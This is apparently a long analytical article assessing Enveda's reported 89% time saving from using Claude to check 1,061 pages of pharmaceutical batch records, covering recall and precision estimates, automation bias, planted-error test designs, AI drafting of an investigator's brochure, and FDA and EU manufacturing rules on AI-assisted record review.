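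There was also only one timed run with a published result. Claude may raise different flags when it processes the same pages again, and adjudicators work at different speeds. The press accounts give no range of times for the checker and no individual times for the four reviewers, so nobody can calculate a margin of error for the 89%. Whether the saving would remain large despite ordinary variation depends again on the baseline. If one full reading takes 26 hours, the saving would fall below half only if the assisted time exceeded 13 hours, more than four times the measured figure. If one reading takes 6.5 hours, the saving would fall below half once the assisted time exceeded 3.25 hours, only 24 minutes longer than the measured run.

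The 2.85 hours may also cover only some of the findings. Health Data Management wrote that the checker identified the 11 human-found issues "across multiple runs", which could mean that every run found all 11 or that it took several runs to find them all. If a company needed three runs of 2.85 hours each, the total would be 8.55 hours and the saving would be 67%. The real total would probably be lower, since an adjudicator can quickly dismiss a flag that an earlier run raised.

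The adjudicator's familiarity with the packet could have shortened the run too. If the person who assessed the human findings also adjudicated the checker's flags, that person already knew about 11 real problems and could confirm them almost at once, while someone new to the packet would have to look up each one. The press accounts don't identify the adjudicator or give the order of the two reviews.

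Enveda built the checker, supplied the packet, reported the times and decided which additional issues were relevant. A company that evaluates its own product can, without falsifying anything, choose a legible packet, report its fastest run or stop timing at a convenient point. 日本時事新聞 notes that the figures for all the partnerships come from the companies themselves. Anthropic also has an interest in the result, because it sells access to Claude.

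Still, Enveda has good reason to want a reliable checker, because it is responsible for the drug that trial participants take. It also disclosed the misread note and used outside consultants for the human review, although the press accounts don't show whether the consultants checked the timing. Favourable choices in the measurement could easily move the result by several percentage points, but they are unlikely to account for the entire gap between 26 hours and three hours. The uncertainty about the baseline is more serious, because it could change the time for one full reading by a factor of four.

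A stronger test would use perhaps ten packets that Enveda had not used to develop the checker, drawn from several manufacturers. For each packet, two randomly assigned people would review the pages, one by hand and the other with the checker. Each would stop the clock once they had a list of issues ready to send to the manufacturer. The report would give staff hours and elapsed time separately for every packet. If one full reading takes 26 hours and an assisted review takes 2.85, the ten comparisons would take about 290 hours, or a little over seven weeks of work for one person.

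## What the checker found, and what it could miss

Enveda's four reviewers and its outside consultants found 11 actionable issues in the 1,061 pages. The checker found all 11, and in the timed run it also flagged seven issues that the people had missed. Enveda's team considered these seven relevant and resolved them with the manufacturer.

On a panel in Las Vegas, Wee described the seven more strongly, saying "we found seven major findings in our batch record", according to Health Data Management. "Major" can be a technical term. European inspectors grade deficiencies as critical, major or other, and a major one is a serious departure from GMP that doesn't pose a significant risk of harm to patients. Wee may only have meant that the findings were important. The press accounts don't describe any of the 18 issues, so it's unclear whether the seven were wrong yields or missing initials. But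 Enveda raised all seven with the manufacturer, which takes time at both companies, so they probably weren't trivial.

### The auditor's standard

A member of Enveda's quality team decided which findings counted by asking what an auditor would probably raise. Auditors from a regulator or sponsor read a selection of records and write up observations, normally tying each one to a requirement the manufacturer failed to meet. This is a sensible way to separate real problems from quibbles, because sponsors review records partly to find such problems before an inspector does.

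In the invented record, an auditor would almost certainly raise the wrong yield on page 48. It is less certain that an auditor would raise the blank on page 9, because many would let it go if L.M. had initialled the balance printout.

The standard works less well for oddities that break no rule. An auditor who doesn't know the chemistry would probably pass over a reaction that took nine hours instead of the usual four. If Enveda's reviewers noticed something like this, they may have left it off the list of 11, in which case missing it would not have lowered the checker's score. The results therefore mostly measure how well the checker finds documentation and compliance faults, and are weaker evidence of whether it can spot unusual process behavior.

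The standard also depends on one person's prediction. Health Data Management does not report a second adjudicator, or whether the first knew which findings came from the software. Someone who helped build a checker may be a little more likely to accept its flags.

### Did every run find all 11?

Health Data Management reports that the checker found the 11 issues "across multiple runs". This shows that each issue turned up in at least one run, but not that any single run found all 11.

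Other reports dropped the qualification. webindia123's *Anthropic uses Claude to generate 35,000 antibody designs for food allergy treatment* (2026), an agency story, and 龙 describe one review that identified all 11 issues and flagged seven more. Health Data Management ties only the seven to the timed run, which took under three hours. A reader of the other two reports would conclude that this single run produced 18 good findings, which may be true.

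The difference matters because a language model's output varies from run to run. Suppose a single run has a 70% chance of finding any given problem. It would find about eight of the 11 on average, and all 11 only 2% of the time. If three such runs missed problems independently, together they would find 97% of the problems on average and have a 74% chance of finding all 11. A company that runs the checker once would get the worse, single-run results.

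The other runs may also have flagged valid problems that were absent from the timed run, but the reports give additional issues only for the timed run.

### What 11 out of 11 can show

Recall is the share of real problems that a search finds. Measured against the people's list, the checker's recall was 11 out of 11, or 100%. With so few issues, though, a fairly mediocre checker could get a perfect score by luck. The usual way to allow for this is to ask how low the true recall could be before a perfect score became very unlikely, with 2.5% as the conventional cut-off for the lower end of a 95% interval. If *r* is the true recall, the chance of finding 11 out of 11 is *r* multiplied by itself 11 times, so

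*r*¹¹ = 0.025, which gives *r* = 0.715.

The interval therefore runs from about 72% to 100%, and a checker at the low end would miss more than one problem in four.

Even this lower limit assumes that the 11 issues are separate tests. If six of them were the same operator forgetting the same initials on six pages, a checker that found one would probably find them all, so there would be only six different problems. The lower limit would then be 54%.

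The interval also describes the combined results of the runs. If there were three runs and their misses were independent, each would need a recall of only 34% to reach a combined recall of 72%. But the misses are not fully independent, because the same smudged page is likely to cause misses in every run, so extra runs add less. The lower limit for a single run is probably between 34% and 72%, but calculating it would require the results of each run.

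### The number of rejected flags

Precision is the share of flags that are real problems. It can't be calculated here because the press accounts don't say how many flags the adjudicator rejected. If the timed run did find all 18 issues and the only other flag was the misread handwritten note, precision was 18 out of 19, or 95%. With 28 flags in total, which would have fitted into the three hours at five minutes each, it would be 64%. With 100, it would be 18%.

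Poor precision mainly wastes time, but it can also lead people to miss problems. An adjudicator who has rejected 20 flags in a row will probably give the next one less attention, and that flag may point to a real error, such as a wrong yield.

Health Data Management reports only one error by the checker, a misread handwritten note, and the checker was right to mark the doubtful handwriting for verification. There were probably other misreadings in the packet. If the 1,061 pages contained 3,000 handwritten entries and Claude read 99.9% of them correctly, it would still have misread three. Most misreadings do no harm, but one that turns a bad value into an acceptable one, as when 16:20 becomes 18:20, would not be flagged, and the reported count can include only misreadings that somebody noticed.

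### Estimating what nobody found

There is a standard method for estimating how many things two searches both missed, which ecologists use to count fish. They catch some, mark them, put them back and later catch a second batch. If half of the second batch have marks, the first catch probably took about half the fish in the lake. Here, what the people found is one catch and what the checker found is the other.

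| | Checker flagged it | Checker did not flag it |
|---|---|---|
| People found it | 11 | 0 |
| People missed it | 7 | Unknown |

The people found 11 of the checker's 18 issues, or 61%. If they were equally good at finding everything else, their 11 findings are 61% of all the problems in the packet, and the total is

11 ÷ 0.61 = 18.

The two searches had already found 18 between them, so the estimate for the unknown box is zero.

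I would be suspicious of an estimate, based on one packet, that no problems are left. The estimate is zero because the table shows zero problems that only the people found, which makes the checker's estimated detection rate 100%. With such small numbers, this is unreliable even if the method's assumptions hold. If the packet contained 20 problems, there would be a 19% chance that the checker's 18 included all 11 that the people found. With 23 problems, the chance would be about 2%. So I wouldn't be surprised if two problems were still undiscovered, but I would be if there were five.

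The result would also change if the timed run missed a few of the 11. If it found eight of them plus the seven additional issues, the people would have found eight of the checker's 15, or 53%. The estimated total would then be 11 ÷ 0.53, or about 21, and both the people and that run would have missed about three problems.

The more serious weakness is the assumption that the two searches are independent, meaning that a problem the people miss is no harder for the checker to find than any other. This can fail when a page is missing. Suppose nobody scanned page 33 of the invented record, where the operators should have noted the condition of the filter. Neither the people nor the checker can find a fault on a page they don't have. If the packet had ten such problems in addition to the 18, both searches would miss all ten, so the table would be the same and the method would still give a total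 of 18. The people's true recall would be 39% and the checker's 64%.

A blurred scan is a milder case, since it makes a page harder to read for everyone. At the other extreme, an operator may have copied yesterday's temperature without looking at the gauge. The false entry is legible and within limits, so reading the record won't expose it. Missing pages are easy to detect, because ordinary code can compare the printed page numbers with the master instructions, provided the software has read the numbers correctly.

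Dependence can also make the estimated total too high. People may be better than software at noticing strange chemistry but worse at redoing sums, in which case the overlap between their findings would be small and the method would overestimate the total. Enveda's overlap was complete, so there is no sign of this, although the auditor's standard may have excluded the kind of finding the chemists were more likely to make.

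Most of these difficulties don't affect the upper limit on the share of problems the people found. If all seven additional issues were real by the same standard as the 11, the people found at most 61% of the problems, since any undiscovered problem would lower their share. The checker's recall has no such limit and could be anything from well under 72% to 100%.

### The pages without flags

The main risk in using the checker is that a person who looks only at flags won't see errors on unflagged pages. Enveda's adjudicator could not have read more than a small part of the packet in under three hours, so if the checker misses a wrong yield, nobody else at the sponsor is likely to find it.

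This doesn't necessarily make the review worse than a human one. Suppose a packet contains 20 faults. Suppose also that the checker finds 72% of them, the low end of its interval, while a full human reading finds 61%, that the misses are independent, and that the adjudicator recognises every real problem among the flags. The table gives the average number of faults that would remain.

| How the sponsor reviews the packet | Faults missed out of 20 |
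|---|---|
| People read every page without the checker | 7.8 |
| A person adjudicates the flags only | 5.6 |
| A person adjudicates the flags and reads a random 10% of pages | 5.3 |
| People read every page, then adjudicate the flags | 2.2 |

Even with a pessimistic estimate of its recall, the checker finds more faults here than human reading does. But reading every page and then using the checker would leave fewer than half as many faults as using the checker alone. That would take about 29 hours instead of three, so a company can't get both the 89% saving and the best detection. If a single run's recall were only 50%, reviewing only the flags would miss ten faults, and the company would have been better off with its old process.

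Reading a random tenth of the pages catches few of the faults the checker missed, because only about a tenth of them are on those pages and the reader overlooks some of those. Over many packets, though, the company could use the faults found on unflagged pages to estimate how much its checker misses. To catch more faults in a particular packet, the reader would do better to choose pages by risk and always include the steps that matter most for quality.

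The flags can also make people less careful with the pages they do read. Radiology has the best evidence, because software has marked suspicious areas on breast X-rays for decades. In *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (2004), Alberdi, Povyakalo, Strigini and colleagues showed 20 film readers 60 sets of X-rays with the software's marks. Half of the sets contained cancer. Another 19 readers saw the same X-rays without the marks. The readers who had the marks found fewer of the cancers, and the difference was greatest for cancers the software had failed to mark correctly. The readers seem to have taken the absence of a mark as a sign that nothing was there.

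The researchers chose many cases in which the software failed, so the experiment shows that the effect exists but exaggerates its harm in ordinary use. On the other hand, these readers could all see the whole X-ray, while an adjudicator who opens only flagged pages can't notice anything on the others.

A more recent experiment, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023) by Dratsch, Chen, Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues, tested wrong advice instead of missing marks. Twenty-seven radiologists graded 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists graded about 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists were misled less often, but their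 accuracy still fell from 82% to 46%. A quality reviewer can usually settle whether 11.24 ÷ 13.22 is 85.0%, while the grade of a mammogram is partly a matter of judgement. This should make it easier for the reviewer to reject a wrong flag, but it doesn't help them find a fault that has no flag.

People in drug manufacturing have already relied on AI that left something out. The consultancy Exponent (2026) quotes a warning letter from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to a company that had distributed drugs without process validation, the work that shows a process can reliably make the product. According to the letter, the company told investigators that it hadn't known about the requirement because its AI agent "never told you it was required". Enveda is unlikely to make so basic a mistake, because its quality staff know the rules and can recognise incomplete advice. Still, the omission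 went uncorrected because the AI's output gave no hint that anything was missing, and a missed fault would go uncorrected for the same reason.

### Unaided reviewers miss errors too

It is fairer to compare the checker with human reviewers than with a perfect reader. Seven issues in Enveda's packet got past its four reviewers, the consultants and presumably the manufacturer's own quality unit.

Researchers in other fields have found the same using planted errors. In *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability to detect them?* (2008), Schroter, Black, Evans and colleagues sent medical papers containing nine major errors each to 607 reviewers for the BMJ. On the first paper, the reviewers reported 2.6 of the nine on average. Quality reviewers should do better than this, because judging a medical paper is less clearly defined than checking a batch record, and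 a reviewer who has decided to reject a paper may stop listing its faults. But most of the 1,061 pages contain nothing wrong, and people tend to miss more faults when faults are rare.

So I don't think the possibility of missed errors is a reason to go back to reading by hand. It is a reason to be wary of reviewing only the flags, because a company has very little evidence about what a new checker misses, while years of audits and complaints have shown it roughly what its human reviewers miss. The checker's misses may also be more alike, since a checker that misreads one form will misread it in every batch, whereas four readers tend to miss different things.

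### A test with planted errors

To measure how many errors the checker misses, testers would plant known errors in copies of real records and count how many it finds. Some errors should be easy, and others should target a particular weakness, as in the examples below.

| Change to the copy | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Remove a second signature and any explanation for it | Finding an omission on one page |
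| Remove a second signature but leave the initialled balance printout in the attachments | Avoiding a false flag |
| Replace a correct yield with a wrong one that is within limits | Collecting numbers from several pages and redoing the sum |
| Lengthen a hold time so that it crosses midnight and exceeds its limit | Comparing dates as well as clock times |
| Write a temperature of 68 °C that looks like 63 | Reading handwriting without assuming the expected value |
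| Take out a whole page | Noticing that something is absent |
| Double a reaction time without breaking any rule | Recognising unusual chemistry |

The planted entries have to look genuine. If the testers type a number over a scan, the checker may flag the entry because of the odd lettering rather than the fault, so someone should write the page out by hand and scan it again.

About 100 planted errors would be enough to usefully estimate the checker's recall, the share of errors it finds. If it found 90, the 95% interval would be roughly 82% to 95%. If it found all 100, the lower limit would be 96%, compared with 72% for finding all of 11 issues. The errors should also be about as rare as in real records. Enveda's packet had 18 known issues in 1,061 pages, or one every 59 pages, so 100 errors would need about 5,900 pages. One person reading 41 pages an hour would take 144 hours to review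 them, which is manageable for a large manufacturer but a lot for a small sponsor. Several sponsors could share the work if their contract manufacturers agreed.

The records should come from several sites, with separate results for each. A checker with an average recall of 90% might find 98% of the errors in one manufacturer's electronic printouts and 70% in another's faxed forms. A sponsor that uses only the second manufacturer couldn't tell this from the overall figure.

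The testers should run each record through the checker perhaps five times and publish every result. This would settle the question that the phrase "across multiple runs" leaves open, and show whether a second run is worthwhile.

Real records contain natural errors as well as planted ones, so people still have to judge some of the flags. These adjudicators must not know whether a finding came from the checker or from a person, so someone would first rewrite all the findings in one format and shuffle them. Two adjudicators would assess each finding separately, and a third would settle disagreements. Counting every rejected flag would then give the checker's precision.

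To measure over-reliance, the testers would randomly assign reviewers to read the records without flags, to judge only whether each flag was correct, or to read every page with the flags visible. They would also hide a random tenth of the correct flags. If reviewers without flags found 60% of the errors behind those hidden flags and reviewers who could see the other flags found 40%, trusting the checker would have reduced the share of errors found by 20 percentage points.

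Reviewers who know they are being tested will probably read more carefully than usual. Airports avoid this problem by inserting fake images of weapons into luggage X-rays during ordinary shifts. A sponsor could similarly plant errors in the copies the checker works from, which would leave the authoritative record unchanged. The sponsor would have to keep a list of the planted errors and remove them before anyone asked the manufacturer about one, such as a missing signature.

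## Drafting regulatory documents with Claude

日本時事新聞 reports that in another Enveda experiment, Claude wrote first drafts of two important regulatory documents. One took four hours, compared with about three months for people. In the other, Enveda's normal human review found one minor error. The 89% reduction doesn't cover this work, which also carries a different risk. Claude's drafting mistakes could put new errors into an application to a regulator, whereas any fault the checker misses was already in the record.

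### Which documents Claude drafted

Health Data Management describes the drafts as parts of an application to begin clinical testing. In the United States, this is an Investigational New Drug application (IND), which a sponsor sends to the FDA before testing a new drug in people. IntuitionLabs says an IND contains reports and summaries of laboratory and animal studies, chemistry, manufacturing and controls (CMC) data, the trial protocol, an investigator's brochure and supporting forms.

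One of Enveda's two documents was the investigator's brochure. Reviewers corrected a unit-conversion error in it before Enveda sent it to the FDA. This is very probably the "minor error" in the Japanese report. If so, the four-hour drafting time applies to the other document, not the brochure. The press accounts don't name that other document. It could be a CMC section, since it was Enveda's manufacturing chemists who were short of time, but it could equally be a summary of animal studies.

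An investigator's brochure summarises the sponsor's information about a drug that is relevant to giving it to people. It covers the drug's chemistry and formulation, its effects in animals, how the body absorbs and clears it, the results of any earlier trials, and the side effects to expect. The investigators are the doctors who run the trial, and most of them had no part in developing the drug. If a participant's heart rate jumps after the second dose, the doctor can check the brochure to see whether the same thing happened in dogs, at what dose, and whether it wore off.

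Ethics committees use the brochure to judge whether the risks to participants are acceptable, and the sponsor's safety staff rely on it too. Under US rules, the sponsor must urgently report a serious side effect to the FDA if the drug may have caused it and it is "unexpected", which normally means the brochure doesn't list it. If a draft wrongly listed liver failure as a known side effect, the staff might not urgently report the first real case.

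### What the four hours include

The four hours probably cover only drafting. 日本時事新聞 gives that figure for a first draft, and neither it nor 龙, who reports the same two durations, mentions review or correction as part of it. The three months could be the time a writer needs for a first draft, or the time until the document is ready to submit, including weeks of waiting for colleagues' comments.

Suppose the three months are 65 working days, 40 for writing and 25 for review and correction. Cutting the writing to half a day saves 99% of the writing time. But if review and correction still take 25 days, the whole job takes 25.5 days instead of 65, a saving of 61%. A poor draft would take longer to review and correct, so it would save less time.

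Evidence from other drafting software suggests that review takes up much of the remaining time. Weave's AutoIND drafts IND documents using only material the sponsor uploads. The Scientist's *IND Applications Are Tedious. Can AI Help?* describes a user, McMahon, who spent an hour tidying each draft and then sent it to consultants without telling them how it was made. They asked for stylistic changes but found the content accurate. Sponsors still have to verify all the data, as they would with a human draft, and according to the article this makes refinement the slowest stage of the application.

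*Human-AI Collaboration Increases Efficiency in Regulatory Writing* (2025) measured AutoIND's speed more formally. The researchers timed the software as it wrote complete first drafts of the summaries of animal and laboratory studies, and an experienced assessor graded the drafts in seven categories, including correctness and completeness. They took the manual times from industry benchmarks instead of timing human writers. Enveda's three-month figure may also be a rule of thumb.

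That study at least reports both a time and a quality grade for the same drafts. The press accounts of Enveda's experiment give a time for one document and an error count for the other, so neither document has both measurements.

### How a unit slip passes through a dose table

Health Data Management doesn't say which units Claude confused, or where in the brochure. If the error was minor, it was presumably not a thousandfold mistake in a dose. But micrograms (µg) are easy to confuse with milligrams (mg), which are a thousand times larger. On a poor scan, µ looks like m. Some old word-processor files also store µ as the letter m in a special font, so extracting the text without the font turns "µg" into "mg".

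In the invented example below, the sponsor gave a potent drug to dogs and found that the highest dose that caused no harm was 90 µg per kilogram of body weight per day. To find a safe starting dose for people, toxicologists commonly divide a dog dose by 1.8, multiply by a body weight of 60 kg, and divide by ten as a safety margin. The right-hand column shows the result if the drafter copies the first unit wrongly but does everything else correctly.

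| Line in the brochure | Correct | After the slip |
|---|---|---|
| Highest dose without harm in dogs | 90 µg/kg | 90 mg/kg |
| Equivalent dose in people (divide by 1.8) | 50 µg/kg | 50 mg/kg |
| Dose for a 60 kg person | 3,000 µg (3 mg) | 3,000 mg |
| Highest starting dose (divide by 10) | 300 µg | 300 mg |

The wrong column looks fine because many ordinary pills contain 300 mg and every calculation is right. A reviewer who redoes the arithmetic won't find the error. That check would catch an error halfway down the table, for example if the second line gave 50 µg/kg and the third gave 3,000 mg, but the reviewer has to open the report of the dog study to catch one in the first line.

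Anybody is unlikely to swallow 300 mg, because if the trial used 100 µg capsules, that dose would take 3,000 of them and a pharmacist would question the order. A false safety margin could go unnoticed for longer. Suppose the protocol allows a top dose of 1 mg. The harmless dose in dogs corresponds to 3 mg in a person, so the true margin is threefold, but an ethics committee that relied on the wrong column would calculate a margin of 3,000. It might then approve less frequent blood tests than the drug requires.

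### Why drafts need a different review

The checker's worst failure is to miss a problem, which leaves the record as the manufacturer wrote it. A drafter can also leave out a finding, such as liver damage in two of eight dogs, or add a false statement that goes to the FDA unless somebody removes it.

Enveda's adjudicator could work through a list of possible problems in under three hours, but whoever reviews a draft brochure has to check every sentence, because nothing marks the false ones. Health Data Management makes a similar distinction, noting that a drafting system has to preserve facts and units as it turns evidence into narrative, and that each job needs its own review of how errors can enter.

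The reviewer of a draft should trace every number, with its unit, to the study report it came from. If a brochure contains 800 numbers and one is wrong, a reviewer who checks a random tenth of them has a 90% chance of missing the error. Checking all 800 at a minute each would take a little over 13 hours, more than three times as long as Claude took to draft Enveda's other document. If the software linked each number to the exact table in the source and each check took 15 seconds, checking them all would take three hours and 20 minutes.

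Ordinary code could do part of this by comparing the draft's numbers and units with those in the original data files. Asking a language model to compare the draft with the same scan is a weaker test, because a model that read µg as mg while drafting may well make the same mistake when checking.

Reviewers also need to trace statements without numbers to their sources. "The drug was well tolerated" is a judgement, and the reviewer has to decide whether the study supports it. Tracing won't reveal what the draft leaves out, so somebody also has to work from the sources to the draft, for example by listing every harmful effect in the animal studies and confirming that the brochure mentions each one at the right dose.

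The checker's output needs a lighter review than a drafted document, because reviewers have checked all of it once they have judged each flag. Planted errors can show how much the checker misses, but they would do little to verify a brochure. A good score on batch records is also weak evidence that Claude will copy a dose correctly into new text.

Anthropic's *The Enterprise AI Transformation Guide for Life Sciences* recommends regulatory report writing as one of three good first projects because it speeds up existing work "without altering scientific judgment". This is a little optimistic, since deciding which animal findings belong in a two-page safety summary is a scientific judgement, and a drafter makes it even when not asked to. The project is low-risk only if someone with the relevant expertise reviews the draft properly.

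### Novo Nordisk and Bluenote

Anthropic has reported both larger and smaller time savings from other customers that use Claude to write documents. The best-known example is Novo Nordisk, the Danish maker of Ozempic. Anthropic's customer story *Novo Nordisk accelerates clinical documentation and drug development with Claude* reports that the time to produce clinical study documentation fell from more than ten weeks to ten minutes.

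The main document is the clinical study report, which presents a trial's results and can be 300 pages long. Novo Nordisk's software, NovoScribe, drafts it by combining passages that experts have already approved with details of the trial and material retrieved from company documents. Reusing approved text leaves less room for invented statements, though a wrong number can still end up in an otherwise correct sentence.

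The ten minutes can't include a person reading 300 pages. In the same customer story, Waheed Jowiya, a strategy director at Novo Nordisk, says that Claude cut writing times by 90%, "so we can get documentation directly into human hands for review and approval". Ten weeks of full-time work is 400 hours, so a 90% cut would leave 40 hours, while a cut to ten minutes would be 99.96%. The most likely explanation is that the software generates a report in ten minutes and people then spend days finishing the text, but the story doesn't reconcile the two figures.

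The story's other figures allow a rough estimate of the time saved on a whole report. Novo Nordisk's writers used to average 2.3 reports a year, or one every 22.6 weeks. Suppose each writer handled one report at a time, with ten weeks for writing and 12.6 for review and approval. The story says review cycles have halved, which would leave 6.3 weeks. A report would then take 72% less time than before if writing takes ten minutes, or 68% less if it takes a week. The two results are close because most of the remaining time is review.

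Bluenote sells AI agents, programs that carry out tasks in several steps, to life-science companies. *Bluenote powers intelligent agents for life sciences with Claude*, another Anthropic customer story, reports that the agents speed up the production of regulatory and compliance documents by 50–75%, but gives no sample, baseline or method. The figure could mean a cut in time, which would bring a 100-hour document down to 25–50 hours, or an increase in speed, which would bring it down to 57–67 hours.

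Bluenote's range of 50–75% may look modest because it covers more than first drafts. One of its clients, the cancer diagnostics company Guardant Health, says first drafts now take minutes instead of days, which would be a cut of well over 90%. If both statements are accurate, Bluenote's range probably includes some of the checking and revision that follow a first draft. Bluenote also uses several companies' models, with Claude as the default for technical reports, so Claude may not account for all the time saved.

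Both stories are marketing, and Anthropic chose the customers. Novo Nordisk has since extended the relationship. *Novo looks to Anthropic’s AI models to ‘supercharge’ drug development* (Jensen, 2026) reported in September that the company would also use Claude Science, Anthropic's workbench for researchers. The figures may still be accurate, but neither story includes an error rate for the documents, although Anthropic's guide advises companies to track error rates and the share of documents approved at the first attempt. Novo Nordisk reports positive feedback from regulators, but doesn't say how many reports the regulators saw or what they commented on.

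### Why the percentages can't be ranked

Anthropic's *Life sciences AI adoption index* displays the Novo Nordisk and Bluenote results side by side. Those results and Enveda's 89% don't establish that Claude is best at clinical study reports, fairly good at checking batch records, and weakest at Bluenote's documents, for the reasons shown in the table.

| Reported result | Work that was timed | Baseline | Does the time include human review? |
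|---|---|---|---|
| Enveda, checking: 89% less time | Finding faults in 1,061 existing pages | Four people's review of the same pages | Yes, adjudication of the flags |
| Enveda, drafting: four hours instead of about three months | First draft of one document | Usual time for the work | Probably not |
| Novo Nordisk: ten minutes instead of over ten weeks | Producing clinical study documentation | The company's earlier process | No, review and approval follow |
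| Bluenote: 50–75% faster | Producing regulatory and compliance documents | Unknown | Unknown |

Only the first row compares two reviews of the same pages. The last column alone can reverse a ranking. If the software ran for half an hour and Enveda had stopped timing when it finished, the measured saving on the batch records would have been 98% instead of 89%. The review would have taken just as long, because the adjudicator would still have had flags to work through.

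## What the manufacturing rules require when AI reviews records

American and European rules both let software help review a batch record but leave the decision on the batch to people. They are less clear about whether a person has to read every page. This matters for the 89% reduction in review time because most of Enveda's saving came from pages that nobody read in full during the timed run.

### The quality unit's duties in the United States

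The main American rules for finished drugs are in Part 211 of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations. Section 211.22 gives the quality unit the authority to approve or reject each batch and to review production records for errors. Under section 211.192, the unit must review and approve all production and control records before the company releases the batch, and the company must thoroughly investigate any unexplained discrepancy. This explicitly includes a yield outside the limits in the master instructions, which is the fault behind the wrong percentage on page 48 of the invented record.

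Section 211.22 also makes a sponsor's quality unit responsible for approving or rejecting drugs that another company makes under contract. The sponsor therefore can't leave the whole decision to its contract manufacturer, even if the manufacturer's quality unit has read every page.

Drugs for Phase 1 trials, the first small studies in people, are exempt from Part 211, although federal law still requires GMP in general terms. The exemption ends once the drug becomes available for a Phase 2 or Phase 3 trial. After that, even a batch for a new Phase 1 study has to comply, such as a study of how food affects absorption. Enveda's packet came from a Phase 2 campaign, so Part 211 applies to any finished drug the packet covers.

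### Active ingredient or finished drug?

Part 211 covers finished products such as tablets and capsules. For active ingredients, the FDA relies on the general GMP requirement in federal law and on ICH Q7, a guideline that American, European and Japanese regulators developed with industry. Q7 is a little more flexible than Part 211 about who reviews records. The quality unit reviews the records of critical steps, but other qualified staff may review the rest under procedures the unit has approved.

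Health Data Management describes the packet only as manufacturing records from a Phase 2 campaign, which could mean either kind of production or both. The complaints about paperwork came from Enveda's manufacturing chemists, who mostly do synthesis, so at least some of the pages probably concern the active ingredient. The table shows how much depends on which kind of production the records cover.

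| Product | Main rules | Who reviews the record |
|---|---|---|
| Finished drug for Phase 2 or later, US | Part 211 | The quality unit reviews all production and control records |
| Finished drug for Phase 1 only, US | General GMP requirement in federal law | The sponsor has more freedom in organising the review |
| Active ingredient, US | General GMP requirement and ICH Q7 | The quality unit reviews critical steps; other qualified staff may review the rest |
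| Finished trial drug, EU | EU GMP guide | Quality staff review the record, and a Qualified Person certifies the batch |

The invented record describes a synthesis step, so Q7 would apply to it. The yield would still need an investigation if the step is critical.

### What American rules let software do

Part 211 already lets software replace one person in a two-person check. Under section 211.103, either one person calculates a yield and a second verifies it, or automated equipment calculates it and one person verifies it. Section 211.68 requires companies to check the inputs and outputs of such systems, with more checking for complex or unreliable ones. These provisions were written for production, but they are the closest precedent in Part 211 for a machine that reads records.

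Part 11 of the same title covers electronic records and signatures. Companies must validate their systems for accuracy, reliability and consistent performance, and keep time-stamped audit trails showing who created, changed or deleted a record. An electronic signature must belong to one individual, so Claude can't sign for a review.

Enveda's checker works from read-only copies, so it can't alter the batch record. It is less clear whether Part 11 also applies to the checker's list of flags. It very probably does if a company relies on the list as evidence that it reviewed the record, but the list is closer to a working note if people have read and signed for every page.

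The FDA also published draft guidance on AI in January 2025. A company following the draft has to show, in seven steps, that a model is credible for one defined use, but not that it is valid in general (Drapeau, 2026, *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP*). IFPMA (2026), an international association of drug companies, lists the draft with other FDA documents in a paper on AI in manufacturing, along with FRAME, an FDA programme that treats AI in manufacturing as a priority.

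One step in the guidance rates the model's risk by how much a decision depends on its output and how serious a wrong decision would be. A bad batch would do the same harm however the company used the checker, but the decision depends far more on the checker if nobody reads the unflagged pages. The guidance covers AI that produces information for regulatory decisions, so it fits record review only loosely, but this way of rating risk is still useful.

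The FDA's guidance on software assurance, final since September 2025, covers medical devices rather than drugs. Drug companies can still use its method, which is to consider what would happen if each function failed and to test hardest the functions whose failure would be dangerous. For an AI that checks records, the dangerous failure is missing a fault, so companies would test its fault detection harder than the layout of its list of flags.

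### The Purolea warning letter

On 2 April 2026 the FDA sent a warning letter to Purolea Cosmetics Lab, the company that said its AI agent had never told it about process validation. According to Bioprocess Online (2026), this was the first FDA warning letter with a section on inappropriate use of AI.

Purolea had used AI agents to write specifications, procedures and master production records. A master production record contains the instructions for making every batch of a drug, so one mistake affects them all. If an AI agent had set the hold time in the invented record at 36 hours instead of 24, operators would have followed the wrong limit, and anybody checking their entries against it, human or machine, would have found nothing wrong.

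The FDA cited Purolea under section 211.22(c), which makes the quality unit responsible for approving or rejecting procedures and specifications, because the unit hadn't properly reviewed what the AI agents wrote. The FDA didn't object to the use of AI itself. The FDA Group's *FDA Warning Letter Breakdown* quotes a more general instruction that an authorised person in the quality unit must check and approve "any output or recommendations" from an AI agent. AGG's *Won’t Get Fooled Again* adds that the FDA found the company's response inadequate because it lacked evidence of corrective action.

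Purolea also had more basic problems. RAPS's *FDA warns firm for inappropriate use of AI in drug manufacturing* reports that the quality unit had failed to make sure anyone reviewed batch records before release. The letter is therefore a poor guide to how the FDA would treat a careful company. It also concerns documents that AI wrote, so it applies more directly to Enveda's drafting work than to the checker.

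Still, the instruction covers "any output." Enveda's adjudication satisfies it for flags, because a person decides on each one. It is less clear how it applies to a page without a flag. The checker has in effect reported that it found nothing, and in a flags-only review nobody clears that result.

Anthropic's guide for life-science companies recommends rules for when outputs need human verification and "when they can proceed". A company that took this advice could use an unchecked literature summary in a research meeting, but after the Purolea letter a person would have to check a new limit for a master record.

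### Europe's current rules

The European Union's GMP guide applies to trial drugs from Phase 1 onwards and has no equivalent of the American exemption. A Qualified Person, a named professional whose qualifications the law defines, must certify each batch before a trial can use it. An American sponsor with trial sites in Europe must also meet these requirements.

Chapter 4 of the guide, on documentation, requires a batch record to identify the person who performed each significant step and, where appropriate, the person who checked it. The chapter also sets a precedent for reading less than the full record, because it allows automatic reports to consist of summaries and exceptions where a company continuously monitors and controls a validated process. Manufacturers with electronic batch records use a similar method called review by exception, in which software compares every entry with its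 limits and people examine the entries that fail.

A flags-only review with Claude looks similar, but conventional systems run ordinary code on data that operators typed in, so they can't misread a handwritten 16:20 as 18:20, as Claude could. The precedent shows that European rules don't require a person to read every number, but a company can't simply extend it to scanned handwriting.

Annex 11 covers computerised systems. European Pharmaceutical Review notes that the annex was last substantively updated in 2011 and wasn't written with machine learning in mind. Its general principle still fits the checker well. When a system replaces manual work, quality assurance must not get worse and the overall risk must not rise. Companies must also validate the system and control changes to it. If they record batch release electronically, the system must allow only a Qualified Person to certify the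 batch.

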